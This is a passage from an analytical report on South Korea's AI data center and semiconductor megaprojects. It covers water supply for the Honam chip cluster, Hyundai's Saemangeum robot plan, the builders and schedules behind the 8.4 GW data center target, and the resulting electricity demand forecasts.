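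In June Lee said that investment decisions belonged to the companies, but on 29 November he told reporters that "the government now has a greater role to play than individual firms". He may have meant land and infrastructure, which only the state can provide at this scale.

**Suppliers and workers.** Most of the chip industry is in Gyeonggi Province. Fabs need constant deliveries of chemicals and parts, and engineers from equipment makers who can repair machines quickly. To address this, the government plans to spread the industry across the country, with materials and components in the southeast and packaging in Chungcheong. It also points to Gwangju's roads, airports and seaports. Samsung's suppliers' association says 194 Korean suppliers plan to invest 18.1 trillion won by 2030, but the only part with a published location is 4.4 trillion won for Chungcheong.

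Chey said a new cluster needs skilled workers, among other things. The companies see Gwangju's housing and rail link as advantages for recruiting them, and Samsung said it expected government help with training and living conditions. Moving experienced engineers away from the capital region will still be difficult, especially while the fabs there are also expanding.

**Water** is the best-documented objection. The climate and energy ministry plans to supply the cluster with 650,000 tons of water a day, more than the whole city of Gwangju uses. It expects each fab to need 150,000 to 200,000 tons, according to Nam (2026), in *Drought risk missing in water supply plan for new chip cluster*. Four fabs would need 600,000 to 800,000 tons, so the planned supply is enough only if they stay near the bottom of that range. It also leaves little for suppliers or new residents. City officials have talked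 of as many as nine fabs, though the companies have not confirmed more than four.

Less than a quarter of the 650,000 tons is spare water today. The ministry counts on 50,000 tons of surplus from Juam Dam and 100,000 from Jangheung Dam. Another 300,000 tons depend on expanding storage at Dongbok Dam. The remaining 200,000 tons now generate electricity at Boseong River Dam or irrigate farms below Naju Dam.

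The minister, Kim Sung-whan, rejected the criticism before the June announcement. He said more than a million tons of water a day could be found, and that the region's seven dams held about 1.5 billion tons (김, 2026, *'호남 반도체 물 부족' 논란에⋯기후장관 "하루 100만톤 확보 가능*). The ministry's later plan roughly matches his figure, with 410,000 tons a day in reserve for emergencies. Officials are also studying whether a sewage plant in Gwangju could provide 300,000 tons of recycled water. SK Hynix already uses recycled sewage water at Cheongju, but only about a tenth as much.

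The harder problem is a long drought. Gwangju came close to rationing water in 2022 and 2023. In its national water plan, the government projects a shortage of 78.4 million tons a year in the region during a once-in-50-years drought. The fabs would use about 237 million tons a year, three times that shortage. In September the National Assembly's research service doubted that the dams could supply the cluster reliably and warned of conflict between the Yeongsan and Seomjin river basins (반, 2026, *호남 반도체산단에 물 공급 제대로 될까 우려*). Environmental groups want the government to decide in advance who gets water first.

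The capital region also has a water problem. The ministry expects Yongin to need 1.5 million tons a day, more than twice as much as Honam, and has brought forward the first new supply there by 20 months, to May 2029. Honam's weakness is therefore its small river basins, not unusually high water use by its fabs. Industry officials say the companies need firm plans for both power and water before they can decide when to invest.

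### Robots

The robot project is far smaller than the chip plants. Hyundai Motor plans to spend about 9 trillion won on reclaimed land at Saemangeum. It signed a memorandum on the project with the government in February, four months before Lee presented the three megaprojects. *現代汽車集團斥資9兆 新萬金建機器人AI氫能中心* (吳, 2026) lists 5.8 trillion won for a data center, 1.3 trillion for solar power and 1 trillion for a hydrogen plant. That leaves about 0.9 trillion, a tenth of the total, for the robot factory and everything else.

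Hyundai wants to make 30,000 robots a year there. It plans to start construction in 2028 and finish in 2029. The site is also meant to serve as a "foundry", making robots for smaller companies that have designs but no factory, and to help car parts suppliers move into robotics. Work on the data center is due to start earlier, in March 2027, according to *현대차그룹, 새만금 AI 데이터센터 내년 착공…9조원 투자 속도* (송, 2026). Hyundai intends to use the center to train robots in simulated factories before they work in real ones.

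The government plans bases for humanoid robots at Saemangeum and in Daegu and North Gyeongsang Province. It wants humanoids for ten major industries to be on the market in 2028, and plans to train 10,000 robotics specialists over five years. It also plans "data factories" to collect recordings of physical work for training robots.

Its most concrete target is to deploy more than 1,000 industry-specific robots a year. Hyundai's planned factory could make that many in less than two weeks. The target would help Korean companies test robots in real workplaces, but Hyundai would have to sell most of its output abroad, to other businesses or to its own car plants.

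Hyundai's own plants may be a difficult market for its robots. In January 2026 the company's labor union said that no humanoid could enter a workplace without an agreement between labor and management. Hyundai had just presented a production version of Atlas, the humanoid developed by its American subsidiary Boston Dynamics, and planned to use it at a car plant in Georgia from 2028. The union fears that the robots will replace its members. It cannot easily stop Hyundai from making them at Saemangeum, but it could delay their use in the company's Korean factories.

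## Who is to build the 8.4 gigawatts, where and by when

SK, GS and Naver have published schedules for completing only about 1.5 GW of the planned 8.4 GW by the end of 2029. Even if SK opened its whole 5 GW in 2029, which it has not promised, the total would be 6.4 GW. At the end of November 2026, construction was under way on about 0.2 GW at the new sites.

| Site | Builder | Share of the 8.4 GW | Published stages | State at the end of November 2026 |
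|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulsan | SK Telecom, with Amazon Web Services | 1 GW | 40 MW in November 2027, 100 MW in February 2029, rest undated | First 100 MW under construction |
| Daegu and North Gyeongsang | SK | 2 GW | No separate dates | Planned |
| Honam | SK | 1 GW | No separate dates | Planned |
| Central region | SK | 1 GW | No separate dates | Planned |
| Donghae, first stage | GS | 1.2 GW | 100 MW in the second quarter of 2028, rest by the end of 2029 | Ground broken, permits for 100 MW |
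| Donghae, second stage | GS | 1.2 GW | 2030 | Planned |
| Sejong and unnamed sites | Naver | 1 GW | 55 MW in early 2027, 200 MW by 2028, 1 GW in the "long term" | Existing 47 MW center running, expansion planned |

### How the companies share the target

The presidential office named the three companies, SK, GS and Naver, in June, but Theresia's English account does not give each company's share of the 8.4 GW. Han's report on the briefing has the fullest split. It lists 5 GW for SK, spread over four regions, and 2.4 GW for GS in Gangwon, the northeastern province that includes Donghae. Naver has 1 GW at "Sejong + α", where the alpha stands for sites still to be named.

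According to BizHankook's *Attracting Big Tech AI Data Centers That ‘Devour Water and Electricity’*, the government's press release listed only 4.4 GW for the first phase: 1 GW for SK at Ulsan, 2.4 GW for GS at Donghae and 1 GW for Naver at Sejong. The accounting firm Samil PwC also described the first phase as centered on the same three sites. The 4 GW missing from the release, nearly half of the target, matches SK's shares in the other three regions, for which the government named no towns.

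On 5 July, SK Telecom (2026) confirmed that the group plans "a total of 5GW", but it gave locations for little more than 3 GW: more than 2 GW in the southeast and 1 GW in the southwest. Han's split probably explains the difference. It puts 3 GW in the southeast, across Ulsan, Daegu and North Gyeongsang, and 1 GW in the central region, which SK Telecom did not mention.

The shares of SK and GS are therefore based on the companies' own plans. Naver's share is less firm because the company has not committed to reaching 1 GW by 2029.

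### SK's sites

The only SK site in the plan under construction is in Ulsan, an industrial city on the southeastern coast. SK Telecom is building a 100 MW data center there with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The 2025 schedule, given in IEEE ComSoc's *SK Group and AWS to build Korea’s largest AI data center*, was 40 MW by November 2027 and the full 100 MW by February 2029. In July 2026, SK Telecom still expected to open the site in the second half of 2027, according to The Korea Times.

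The site predates the government's program. SK and AWS announced it in June 2025, and that November SK Telecom's chief executive, Jung Jai-hun, presented a plan to expand it to more than 1 GW. The June 2026 target therefore includes a project SK was already building and an expansion it had already planned. The company has not published dates for the other 900 MW.

SK's remaining 4 GW is much less certain. Chey said in June that SK had already secured power and land for the first 5 GW, but a week later SK Telecom wrote that it would pursue construction by considering "site selection, power supply, and securing key anchor tenants" (the large customers who would fill the buildings). The mention of site selection suggests that SK had not settled all its sites. Chey may have meant that SK had found suitable regions, or had secured sites for only part of the 5 GW.

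SK Telecom also plans to open an "AI factory" with Nvidia in 2027 and expand it to gigawatt scale. In July the company gave neither a location nor a size for the first stage. The factory may be part of one of the four regional projects, so counting it separately could count the same capacity twice.

### SK Telecom's 15 GW and the national 18.4 GW

SK Telecom's plan for 15 GW by 2035 is almost certainly part of the national total of 18.4 GW. SK's 15 GW, GS's 2.4 GW and Naver's 1 GW add up to exactly that figure. Chey also wants to add 10 GW after SK's first 5 GW, which matches the size of the government's second phase. Yun (2026), in *Global AIDC Competition*, counted SK's plan toward the national target and put its share at 81%.

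The government's 18.4 GW already includes SK's data centers, so adding SK Telecom's plan to it, for a total of 33.4 GW, would count them twice. The overlap is easy to miss because SK Telecom announced its plan six days after the government's briefing and did not mention the 18.4 GW. The company did link the plan to the government's goal of making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers.

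If SK's plan is part of the total, the second phase depends entirely on the company. SK described its plan as "up to 15GW" and said it would pace investment according to demand and financing. The government has in effect used SK's upper limit as a national target. If SK stopped at 10 GW, the country would reach 13.4 GW unless other companies filled the gap.

Companies outside the three-company total might also build data centers. GS wants to build beyond Donghae, on land it already owns and on new sites, according to *GS, 30조원 AI 인프라 사업 본궤도⋯허태수 "글로벌 허브 도약 출발점"* (장, 2026). Hyundai plans a data center at Saemangeum. These projects would help the country reach 18.4 GW only if the government changed what it counts.

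Reports also differ on which SK company is investing. Reuters attributed the 1,000 trillion won data center plan to SK Group, but cited an SK Telecom regulatory filing on how to fund it. SK Telecom is to lead the design, construction and operation of the sites. Other group companies are to contribute, including SK Ecoplant in construction, SK Hynix in memory, and the energy companies in power and cooling.

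SK Telecom leads the project but is better described as its developer than as its main investor. In its filing, the company said it was considering money from large technology companies and foreign investors. In 2025 it planned to invest 3.4 trillion won in AI infrastructure by 2028, according to IEEE ComSoc. At its own estimate of 70 trillion won per gigawatt, the first 5 GW would cost 350 trillion won, about a hundred times as much.

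### GS at Donghae

GS broke ground on its data center in Donghae, a port city on the east coast, on 28 November 2026, with President Lee and the science minister present. According to *AI 데이터센터 메가프로젝트 시동… GS, 1.2GW 동해센터 첫삽* (박, 2026), the science ministry called it the first gigawatt-class data center of the megaprojects to start construction. The builder is GS AI Infrastructure, which GS set up on 11 June, less than three weeks before the government's announcement.

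The Donghae project has two stages of 1.2 GW each. For the first, GS plans 700 MW on about 26 hectares of the Bukpyeong 2nd General Industrial Complex and 500 MW on additional land. It expects to finish the first 100 MW in the second quarter of 2028 and the rest of the stage by the end of 2029. Voltgrid News' *GS Breaks Ground on 1.2 GW Donghae AI Data Center* (2026) gives 2030 for the second stage.

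The ceremony was for 1.2 GW, but only the first 100 MW had building and power permits. GS obtained these quickly after signing a memorandum with Gangwon Province and the city in July. The province completed the grid assessment within three months, and the city issued the building permit in October. GS would have about a year and a half to build the first 100 MW and about as long to add the other 1,100 MW. This schedule is possible because builders can work on several halls at once, but GS still needs permits for most of the capacity.

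Land may also become a problem. In July, W.Media's *Gangwon and GS sign agreement for 2.4 GW AI data center campus* (2026) described a 23-hectare site for the whole campus. By November, GS planned to fit 700 MW on a slightly larger area. At that density, 2.4 GW would need about 90 hectares.

**Cost.** GS expects to spend 15 trillion won on the first stage and 30 trillion on both stages, excluding computing equipment. Processors and memory would raise the total to as much as 120 trillion won, the figure in most headlines, including those based on The Korea Times' *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead AI race at data center groundbreaking* (2026). Three-quarters of that 120 trillion won is for equipment, which GS or its customers could buy later, or in smaller amounts if demand were weak.

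GS estimates that building the first stage will require a cumulative 70,000 workers and that running it will employ about 1,000 people, directly and indirectly. The lasting gain in jobs would be small for a project of this cost, although GS also expects suppliers and IT service companies to move to the area.

**Changes to the schedule.** The completion dates have moved several times in five months:

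| When published | First 1.2 GW | Second 1.2 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June | 2030 | 2030, at Dangjin |
| 30 June | 2028 | 2029 |
| July | 2028 | 2029 |
| September | 2028 | Not given |
| November | 2029 | 2030 |

The first row comes from NewsTomato's *‘에너지 명가’ GS의 변신…국내 첫 ‘GW급 데이터센터’ 승부수* (2026), which appeared the day before the government's announcement. At that point GS was planning one data center at Donghae and another at Dangjin, on the west coast. Two days later, *Future Survival at Stake… GS Holdings Joins Naver in All-Out Effort* (Han, 2026) reported that all 2.4 GW would go to Donghae and be ready in 2029. W.Media gave the same dates in July, and *정유·발전 넘어 AI로···GS, 15조 데이터센터 승부수* (김, 2026) still gave 2028 for the first stage in September.

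The November schedule again puts the project's completion in 2030. The government's target of 8.4 GW by 2029 includes both stages, so under GS's current schedule the country would miss the target by 1.2 GW even if everyone else finished on time.

### Why Donghae, and where its power would come from

GS chose Donghae mainly for its power supply. At the groundbreaking it cited the region's abundant power generation, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea seeks to turn AI data center investment into new export* (2026). GS also mentioned transport links, large plots of land and the option of seawater cooling, though it has not announced a cooling design.

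The east coast has large coal and nuclear power stations, but the lines toward Seoul cannot carry all the power these stations could generate. A data center beside them could use the surplus. This would particularly suit GS, which owns a power station in Donghae. Global Energy Monitor's *Bukpyung power station* lists the plant as coal-fired, with two units and a capacity of 1,190 MW, almost exactly the size of the data center's first stage.

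That plant is the most likely supplier, but GS has not confirmed it. The trade directory Baxtel's *GS AI Infra* states that the data center will draw power directly from the plant. But when GS broke ground, Voltgrid News found no report naming the power source or the supply arrangement. GS also had not specified whether its capacity figures covered power for the whole site or only for the computers.

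Local plans suggest that at least the first electricity will come through Kepco's grid. Gangwon Province proposed supplying the site in stages from the Donghae and Bukpyeong substations, according to *'송전제약 PPA' 동해 GS AI데이터센터 전력 해법 될까* (이, 2026). GS has designed an underground line from the Bukpyeong substation and, after consulting residents, routed it around a traditional market.

The data center could connect to the grid and still contract with the coal plant. Under a power purchase agreement, a customer buys electricity from a particular generator for a long period, and the electricity can still travel over the utility's lines. South Korean generators normally sell to Kepco through a power exchange. Since August 2024, the law has allowed direct agreements in areas where transmission capacity is short, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. In September, 이 discussed such an agreement as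 a possible solution for Donghae, but GS had not announced one by the groundbreaking.

The coal plant could not supply the site alone. A power station uses some of its own output, and each unit has to stop for maintenance, which would leave about half the capacity. During maintenance, the data center would need power from the grid or another plant. The second stage would need a further 1.2 GW from elsewhere.

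Officials were still working on the power supply shortly before construction began. Gangwon and Kepco signed a memorandum on 9 September to cooperate on new power lines. *Gangwon State, KEPCO to Expand Power Infrastructure for AI Data Center* (Kim, 2026) describes power supply as the biggest obstacle to attracting AI data centers. In October a government delegation visited Donghae to check progress and look at ways of securing the power infrastructure, according to *120조 동해 AI데이터센터 어디까지 왔나"…정부, 전력·용수 점검* (Edaily, 2026). The first 100 MW has its power permit. There is no published supply contract for the other 2,300 MW, although Donghae has power stations nearby.

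### Naver at Sejong

Naver is expanding its existing data center, Gak Sejong, in the administrative city of Sejong. It has a capacity of 47 MW and is considered the largest single data center in the country, according to BizHankook. Naver plans to install 55 MW of AI equipment from Nvidia in the first half of 2027 and reach 200 MW by 2028.

At the San Francisco summit, NAVER, Nvidia and the investment company Brookfield announced that new investments would raise the first deployment from 55 MW to 200 MW (NAVER, 2026). Han had already reported both figures in June, so the announcement added no capacity to the plan. Brookfield's involvement was new and makes the expansion more credible.

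Naver's remaining 800 MW has no date or confirmed site. Han described the full gigawatt as a long-term goal, but the government counts all of it toward its 2029 target. Han reported that Naver also wants to sell AI infrastructure to customers abroad, including in Southeast Asia.

### What could be running at the end of 2029

The minimum in this table counts only stages for which a company has given both a size and a date. The maximum assumes that SK also opens all of its first 5 GW in 2029.

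| Company | Government target | Minimum from published dates | Maximum from published plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK | 5.0 GW | 0.1 GW | 5.0 GW |
| GS | 2.4 GW | 1.2 GW | 1.2 GW |
| Naver | 1.0 GW | 0.2 GW | 0.2 GW |
| Total | 8.4 GW | 1.5 GW | 6.4 GW |

The result will probably be much closer to 1.5 GW than to 6.4 GW. SK Telecom promised to open its 5 GW "in stages starting in 2029", whereas Yun had reported five days earlier that SK planned to build all 5 GW by 2029. GS could fall further behind, which would make even 1.5 GW too high.

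The government's 2029 target would be hard to meet for sites that start in the first half of 2028, the latest start date Reuters reported. A site that broke ground at the end of June 2028 would have 18 months to open, about as long as GS needs for its first 100 MW. At Ulsan, SK and AWS allowed three years and eight months from their announcement to the full 100 MW.

The fastest sites abroad were built more quickly. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe began building a 1.2 GW campus for OpenAI in June 2024, had the first buildings running about 15 months later and planned to finish in mid-2026. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI took 122 days to start up the first 100,000 processors at its Colossus site in Memphis, though it used an existing factory building. Both sites added gas turbines rather than rely on the grid alone.

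By that standard, GS's plan to build 1.2 GW in three years is feasible if the power is available in time. SK's schedule is harder to meet. At the pace planned for Abilene, a gigawatt site that broke ground in mid-2028 would be complete in mid-2030. To finish by the end of 2029, SK would have to start building in several regions at once by the end of 2027.

**Compared with existing data centers.** South Korea had at least 325 data centers in 2024, with an estimated capacity of just over 2 GW, according to *수요 불분명 '3대 메가' 데이터센터, 35년까지 9배 확장?* (손, 2026). The Asia Business Daily reported 161 data centers for the same year, with contracts for 2.5 GW. The two counts probably use different definitions of a data center, and contracted power is usually higher than what a site can already use.

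Adding 1.5 GW by the end of 2029 would increase the existing stock, estimated at 2 GW, by about three-quarters in three years. The government's target would require adding 2.8 GW a year, which is more than the entire existing stock.

Sites of this size are also new to the country. The average Korean data center has a capacity of about 6 MW, and the first 100 MW at Donghae alone would be twice the size of Gak Sejong. Companies are also building other data centers, which will compete with the new sites for builders and electrical equipment. *South Korea data center market to hit KRW11T by 2029* (Chiang, 2026) reports that in June, before the government's announcement, a researcher at the Korea Data Center Council expected completions to peak in 2028.

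### The 3 GW project in South Jeolla

A 2025 plan was for a 3 GW data center site in South Jeolla Province, costing $35 billion. The investment company Stock Farm Road signed a memorandum for the site with the province's governor. Work was to start in 2025 and finish in 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *South Korea plots to become home to world’s largest AI datacentre*. The province was to help with permits and Stock Farm Road to provide access to capital.

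The project had apparently not started by June 2026, when Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Largest Data Center Projects in South Korea* still listed it as "upcoming", under the name Fir Hills. The government did not include it in the 8.4 GW. SK's 1 GW is the only first-phase capacity assigned to Honam.

Stock Farm Road's $35 billion budget was probably too small from the beginning. At GS's costs, it would pay for the buildings of a 3 GW site but leave little for processors. GS is in a stronger position. Like Stock Farm Road, it began by signing a memorandum with a provincial governor, but it had a building permit within about three months and started construction the following month.

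South Jeolla had also received an earlier promise. In 2023, the trade ministry, Kepco and a group of companies signed a memorandum for up to 25 data centers of 40 MW each at Solaseado, a development in Haenam County, Asia Business Daily reported. The data centers were to total 1 GW and cost 10 trillion won.

Solaseado has since secured the National AI Computing Center, a public-private project led by Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company. The province announced the consortium's selection in May 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung, Naver, and Kakao Join Forces to Build National AI Hub*. The center is to have 15,000 AI processors by 2028 and cost 2.5 trillion won. At the 2.5 kilowatts per processor implied by the San Francisco agreements, it would need about 38 MW, roughly as much as one of the 25 data centers in the 2023 plan.

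## How much electricity the data centers and chip plants need

At 80% of capacity, the first 8.4 GW of data centers would use about 59 TWh a year, a tenth of the electricity South Korea generated in 2025. The full 18.4 GW would use about 129 TWh, more than a fifth. New chip plants would need even more, according to the official forecast of August 2026. In October the climate and energy minister, Kim Sung-whan, indicated that the government would lower the data center part of that forecast because few projects were firm.

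### From gigawatts to terawatt-hours

A data center's yearly electricity use is its capacity multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year and by its average utilization, the share of its capacity that it draws. At full utilization, 8.4 GW of data centers would use 73.6 TWh a year. The table compares the results with the 596 TWh that South Korea generated in 2025.

| Average utilization | 8.4 GW | Share of 2025 generation | 18.4 GW | Share of 2025 generation |
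|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73.6 TWh | 12% | 161.2 TWh | 27% |
| 80% | 58.9 TWh | 10% | 128.9 TWh | 22% |
| 75% | 55.2 TWh | 9% | 120.9 TWh | 20% |
| 40% | 29.4 TWh | 5% | 64.5 TWh | 11% |

Two Korean forecasts support an average load of around 80%. Park Woo-young of the Korea Energy Economics Institute, a state-funded research body, estimated that 18.4 GW would use about 121 TWh a year, according to 류 (2026), in *산업 입지는 전력이 결정"…AI 시대 '전기국가' 전략 본격화*. That is 75% of what 18.4 GW would use running constantly at full power. The committee drafting the national electricity plan expects data centers to add 84.9 TWh in 2040, as Bizhankook's *Inflated by 6 Times Due to 'Rosy' Semiconductor Outlook* reported, and 11.9 GW at the hour of highest demand. Those figures imply an average load of 81% of the peak.

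South Korea's existing data centers seem to run at a much lower rate. The previous national plan put their consumption at 8.2 TWh for 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *2038 Data Center Power Consumption Projected at 30 TWh*. Their contracts with Kepco came to 2.5 GW in 2024, so they would have used about 37% of their contracted power. Owners contract for more than they need at first, and it takes years to fill a building with machines. AI data centers will probably run harder because their processors are too expensive to leave idle, but 80% is still a better guess for a finished, fully rented site than for one in its first years.

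The data centers will also need less electricity in 2029 than the target suggests. The companies have published schedules for only about 1.5 GW of capacity by the end of that year. At 80% utilization, that capacity would use 10.5 TWh a year, less than 2% of the electricity South Korea generated in 2025.

### Whether 8.4 GW covers the whole site

These results assume that 8.4 GW is the power for whole sites, including cooling. The best evidence for this comes from the committee's August forecast. The Asia Business Daily's *"Impact of Mega Projects" Maximum Power Demand Up 19.4%* (2026) reports that companies' data center plans total 20.8 GW of contracted power (the most a customer may draw from the grid). The committee divided this into 10.8 GW for the first phase and 10 GW for the second.

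The second phase is therefore 10 GW in both the government's announcement and the contracted power, which suggests that the announced figures are for whole sites. The first phase fits less well, because its 10.8 GW of contracted power is 2.4 GW more than the announced 8.4 GW. The extra 2.4 GW more likely comes from other companies' projects or from spare capacity in the contracts than from cooling and other overhead. If the 8.4 GW were for the computers alone, the power usage effectiveness (site power divided by computer power) would be a plausible 1.29, but the same overhead would raise the second phase to almost 13 GW, and the committee left it at 10 GW.

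If 8.4 GW did mean computers alone, sites with a ratio of 1.1, typical of very efficient new data centers, would draw up to 9.2 GW and use about 65 TWh a year at 80% utilization. At a ratio of 1.4, they would draw up to 11.8 GW and use 82 TWh. With the same ratios and utilization, 18.4 GW of computers would use 142 to 181 TWh a year. Utilization has a larger effect on annual use than the ratio does, since halving utilization halves annual use.

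### Yearly energy and peak demand

A country needs enough power stations for its hour of highest demand, even if some stand idle for the rest of the year. South Korea's generation averaged 68 GW in 2025, while demand peaked at 95.9 GW, according to Money Today's *Projected 70% Increase in Peak Power Demand by 2040* (2026).

Sources disagree about the record for peak demand. Enerdata's *South Korea expects power consumption increase of 30% by 2040* (2026) gives a peak of 100 GW for 2024, while the Korea Times editorial *Korea's AI ambition faces power crunch* (2026) puts the record at about 104 GW. They may differ in how they count solar power that owners use themselves or sell outside the wholesale market. For any of these figures, 8.4 GW is 8% to 9% of the peak and 18.4 GW is 18% to 19%.

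A constant load takes up a larger share of yearly energy than of peak demand. One gigawatt running all year uses about 8.8 TWh, or 1.5% of 2025 generation, but adds only about 1% to the peak. A gigawatt of air conditioning that runs for 500 hours a year adds the same amount to the peak but uses only 0.5 TWh. The data centers therefore need generators that can run day and night, with the fuel or weather to keep them running, as well as enough capacity for the hottest days. Park made the same point about chip plants, which also run around the clock and raise demand at all hours.

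Existing power stations with spare capacity at night or in spring could supply part of this energy, but not on a summer day when they are already needed for other demand. Fewer new stations would be needed if data centers cut their use during the few hours when demand is highest. Operators can pause the training of a model more easily than a service that answers users. The committee does not seem to expect many such cuts, since its 84.9 TWh averages 9.7 GW over the year and it assumes a higher draw of 11.9 GW at the peak.

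### Adding the chip plants

Park estimated that the chip clusters would need another 20 GW by 2041 and use 140 TWh a year. The data centers bring the total to 38.4 GW and about 260 TWh a year. The widely repeated forecast that the megaprojects would add demand close to half of present generation comes from this estimate. The Asia Business Daily's *Power Demand Surges by 38GW for AI and Semiconductors* gives the share as 40% to 50%. Based on 2025 generation of 596 TWh, it is 44%.

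The estimate assumes that companies build everything, with all the data centers running by 2035 and the chip plants by 2041. It also compares demand 10 to 15 years away with generation in 2025, although generation will grow by then. The 44% is a fair measure of how much generation the country would have to add, but the megaprojects' share of electricity in 2041 would be much lower.

The committee expects chip plants and other advanced industry to add 24.6 GW to peak demand in 2040 and 170.5 TWh to consumption, twice its consumption figure for data centers. It started from about 40 GW of contracted power and kept the 36.8 GW it considered most feasible, which covers the faster schedule at Yongin, the new Honam fabs, and expansion at Pyeongtaek and Cheongju. The added peak demand is about two-thirds of that 36.8 GW.

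The committee's figures for chips and data centers add up to 255 TWh, almost the same as Park's total. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because Park counted all 18.4 GW of data centers, while the committee left out the second phase and assumed more electricity for chips.

On 2 July, 이 (2026) reported in *12차 전기본 막바지…추가 원전 기대에 두산에너빌리티 '주목'* an official figure of 24.7 GW for the power facilities the megaprojects would need. If that included all 18.4 GW of data centers, it left only 6.3 GW for chip plants, so it probably excluded most of the fabs at the existing sites.

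In September the energy minister said AI alone would add 25 to 30 GW of demand, according to 财闻's *AI与芯片扩产推高电力需求，韩国或加码核电* (2026). That is far above the committee's 11.9 GW for data centers. The minister was probably referring to the increase of about 27 GW that the committee had just made to its forecast of total peak demand, mostly because of chips.

### The national forecast before and after June

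Every two years the government draws up a 15-year Basic Plan for electricity supply and demand. Its demand forecast determines how many power stations the country plans for. The 12th plan will cover 2026 to 2040. The committee published its first forecast for that plan on 22 April, two months before the megaprojects, and a second on 20 August. The table gives the base case of each.

| | 11th plan, for 2038 | April draft, for 2040 | August revision, for 2040 |
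|---|---|---|---|
| Total consumption | 624.5 TWh | 657.6 TWh | 847.3 TWh |
| Extra demand from advanced industry | 1.1 TWh | 29.3 TWh | 170.5 TWh |
| Extra demand from data centers | 15.5 TWh | 26.5 TWh | 84.9 TWh |
| Peak demand | 129.3 GW | 131.8 GW | 158.4 GW |

"Extra" means demand on top of what an economic model predicts from growth and past consumption. The Asia Business Daily's *Peak Power Demand Projected to Reach 131.8 GW by 2040* describes how the committee calculated the April forecast. The committee started with 612.4 TWh from the model, then added demand from advanced industry and data centers, and 112.6 TWh for electrification, such as replacing gas boilers with heat pumps. The total was 780.8 TWh before the committee subtracted savings from demand management, which encourages customers to use less electricity or use it at other times.

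The April draft differed only slightly from the 11th plan. Even its high case, 694.1 TWh according to The Korea Times' *Power demand forecast to increase nearly 30% by 2040* (2026), was far below the August base case. In four months, the committee raised its 2040 forecast by 190 TWh, nearly a third of what South Korea generated in 2025.

Almost all the increase came from the megaprojects. Chip plants and other advanced industry added 20.6 GW to the peak and data centers 7.9 GW, while a better outlook for economic growth added about 1 GW. The peak in the August high case is 165 GW, about 70% above the 2025 peak.

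Kim told the National Assembly on 26 October that the ministry was reviewing how much of the forecast demand to include in the plan, because less of it had turned out to be firm than he expected. He said companies had made very hopeful estimates in June and the planners had accepted them as far as possible (송 (2026), in *기후장관, AIDC 전력전망치 축소 시사…'12차 전기본 연말∼내년초 보고'*). 이데일리's *김성환 “AIDC 전력수요 확정된 사업 많지 않아…12차 전기본에 현실적 반영* (2026) reported that few of the data center projects had confirmed investment plans.

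The government was considering leaving out 3 to 4 GW of the 11.9 GW, according to 서울신문's *AIDC 전력 수요 생각보다 안 커”… 3~4GW 제외될 듯* (2026). That would reverse 38% to 51% of the data center increase since April. At the utilization implied by the committee's figures, the remaining 8 to 9 GW would use roughly 56 to 63 TWh a year, still more than twice the April figure.

The final number is due at the end of December or in early January, when Kim expects to report the plan to the Assembly. He had aimed for October, but a public consultation on nuclear power delayed it.

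### The dispute over the forecast

Critics' best evidence is that developers ask for far more power than they use. By the end of 2023, developers had requested 49 GW for 732 new data centers. That averages 67 MW each, more than four times the average data center's contract in 2024. Kepco found in an audit that 67.7% of the notices it had received about planned electricity use were phantom, according to 김 (2026), in *AIDC·반도체 산단에 ‘전력 허수 경보’…정밀 수요예측 체계 시급*. A developer can inquire about several sites and build on only one, or never find a customer.

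This rate does not apply directly to the megaprojects, because their three builders are large companies with public commitments. But SK has not yet named sites for much of its 5 GW, and in October Kim came close to admitting that the same problem exists here.

London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) found a similar tendency to overestimate demand in the United States. An environmental law group with an interest in lower forecasts commissioned the report, but the incentive to apply for too much power is the same in both countries.

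The committee had tried to avoid this problem. The 11th plan relied on applications to Kepco, but for the April draft Kim Jihyo of the university KAIST replaced them with a model based on the number of servers. *Not Just How Much, But When*, a separate study by Kim, Lee and colleagues, uses contracted power and other widely available information because detailed data are scarce. The August revision again included companies' own plans in the forecast, this time as contracted power for investments they had announced.

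Another objection is **double counting**. Chip exports drive much of South Korea's economic growth, so a model based on growth already includes some of the electricity that chip plants will use. The committee answered in April that it had removed the overlap and added only the demand that historical data could not capture. Outsiders cannot easily check this. 반 reported in August that the ministry had not released the models and data behind the April forecast, despite promising more transparency. One energy company director also wanted to know what the forecasters assumed about the efficiency of future AI chips.

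The committee also published no low case, in which chip sales fall or companies cancel data centers. Yoo Seung-hoon, a professor at Seoul National University of Science and Technology, asked for one in April, but the August revision again had only base and high cases. The omission is serious because the forecast depends on a few companies and one boom. If demand falls short, the public could have to pay for power stations that rarely run.

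The government's reply is mainly about timing. Kim Sung-whan said in August that a chip plant or data center takes two to three years to prepare, and the power for it takes much longer. If planners waited for every investment decision, the electricity would arrive years late. The committee also said it had included only demand with concrete plans, and it deferred the second phase of data centers to the next Basic Plan. The Korea Times editorial warned against both underestimating and overestimating demand, and called for the government to update its forecasts more often.

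Sung Won-ki, an emeritus professor at Kangwon National University, asked Park whether AI and chips were inflating the forecast again. Park spoke about the need for storage and carbon-free power but did not address the size of the demand.

Long lead times are a good reason to choose sites and start permits early, but a weaker reason to commit to building enough for the whole forecast, since the government revises the plan every two years. 반 argued for using several scenarios and adding capacity in stages as investments go ahead, which would address much of the concern about delay.

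Demand could also exceed the forecast. The components of the August peak add up to about 179 GW, so the committee must be counting on about 21 GW of savings to reach its forecast of 158.4 GW. Those savings are larger than all the demand from the data centers. If they fell short, the country would need more power than forecast even without any new AI project.

Cutting 3 to 4 GW of data centers, as the government is considering, would lower the 2040 peak only slightly, to 154 to 155 GW, about 60% above the 2025 peak. Most of the increase depends on the fabs, including those in Honam that SK Hynix's board has not yet approved, but Kim's doubts in October concerned only the data centers.

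## Power stations that could supply the electricity

South Korea would have to run the first 8.4 GW of data centers mainly on its existing power stations, two nearly finished reactors, and whatever solar power it can add by 2029. The additional reactors that ministers began to discuss in the summer of 2026 would come too late for the first phase, and probably also for the second in 2035.

### The present mix

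In 2024, nuclear plants produced about 32% of South Korea's electricity, coal and gas plants about 28% each, and renewables and fuel cells about 11%. Total generation barely changed in 2025.

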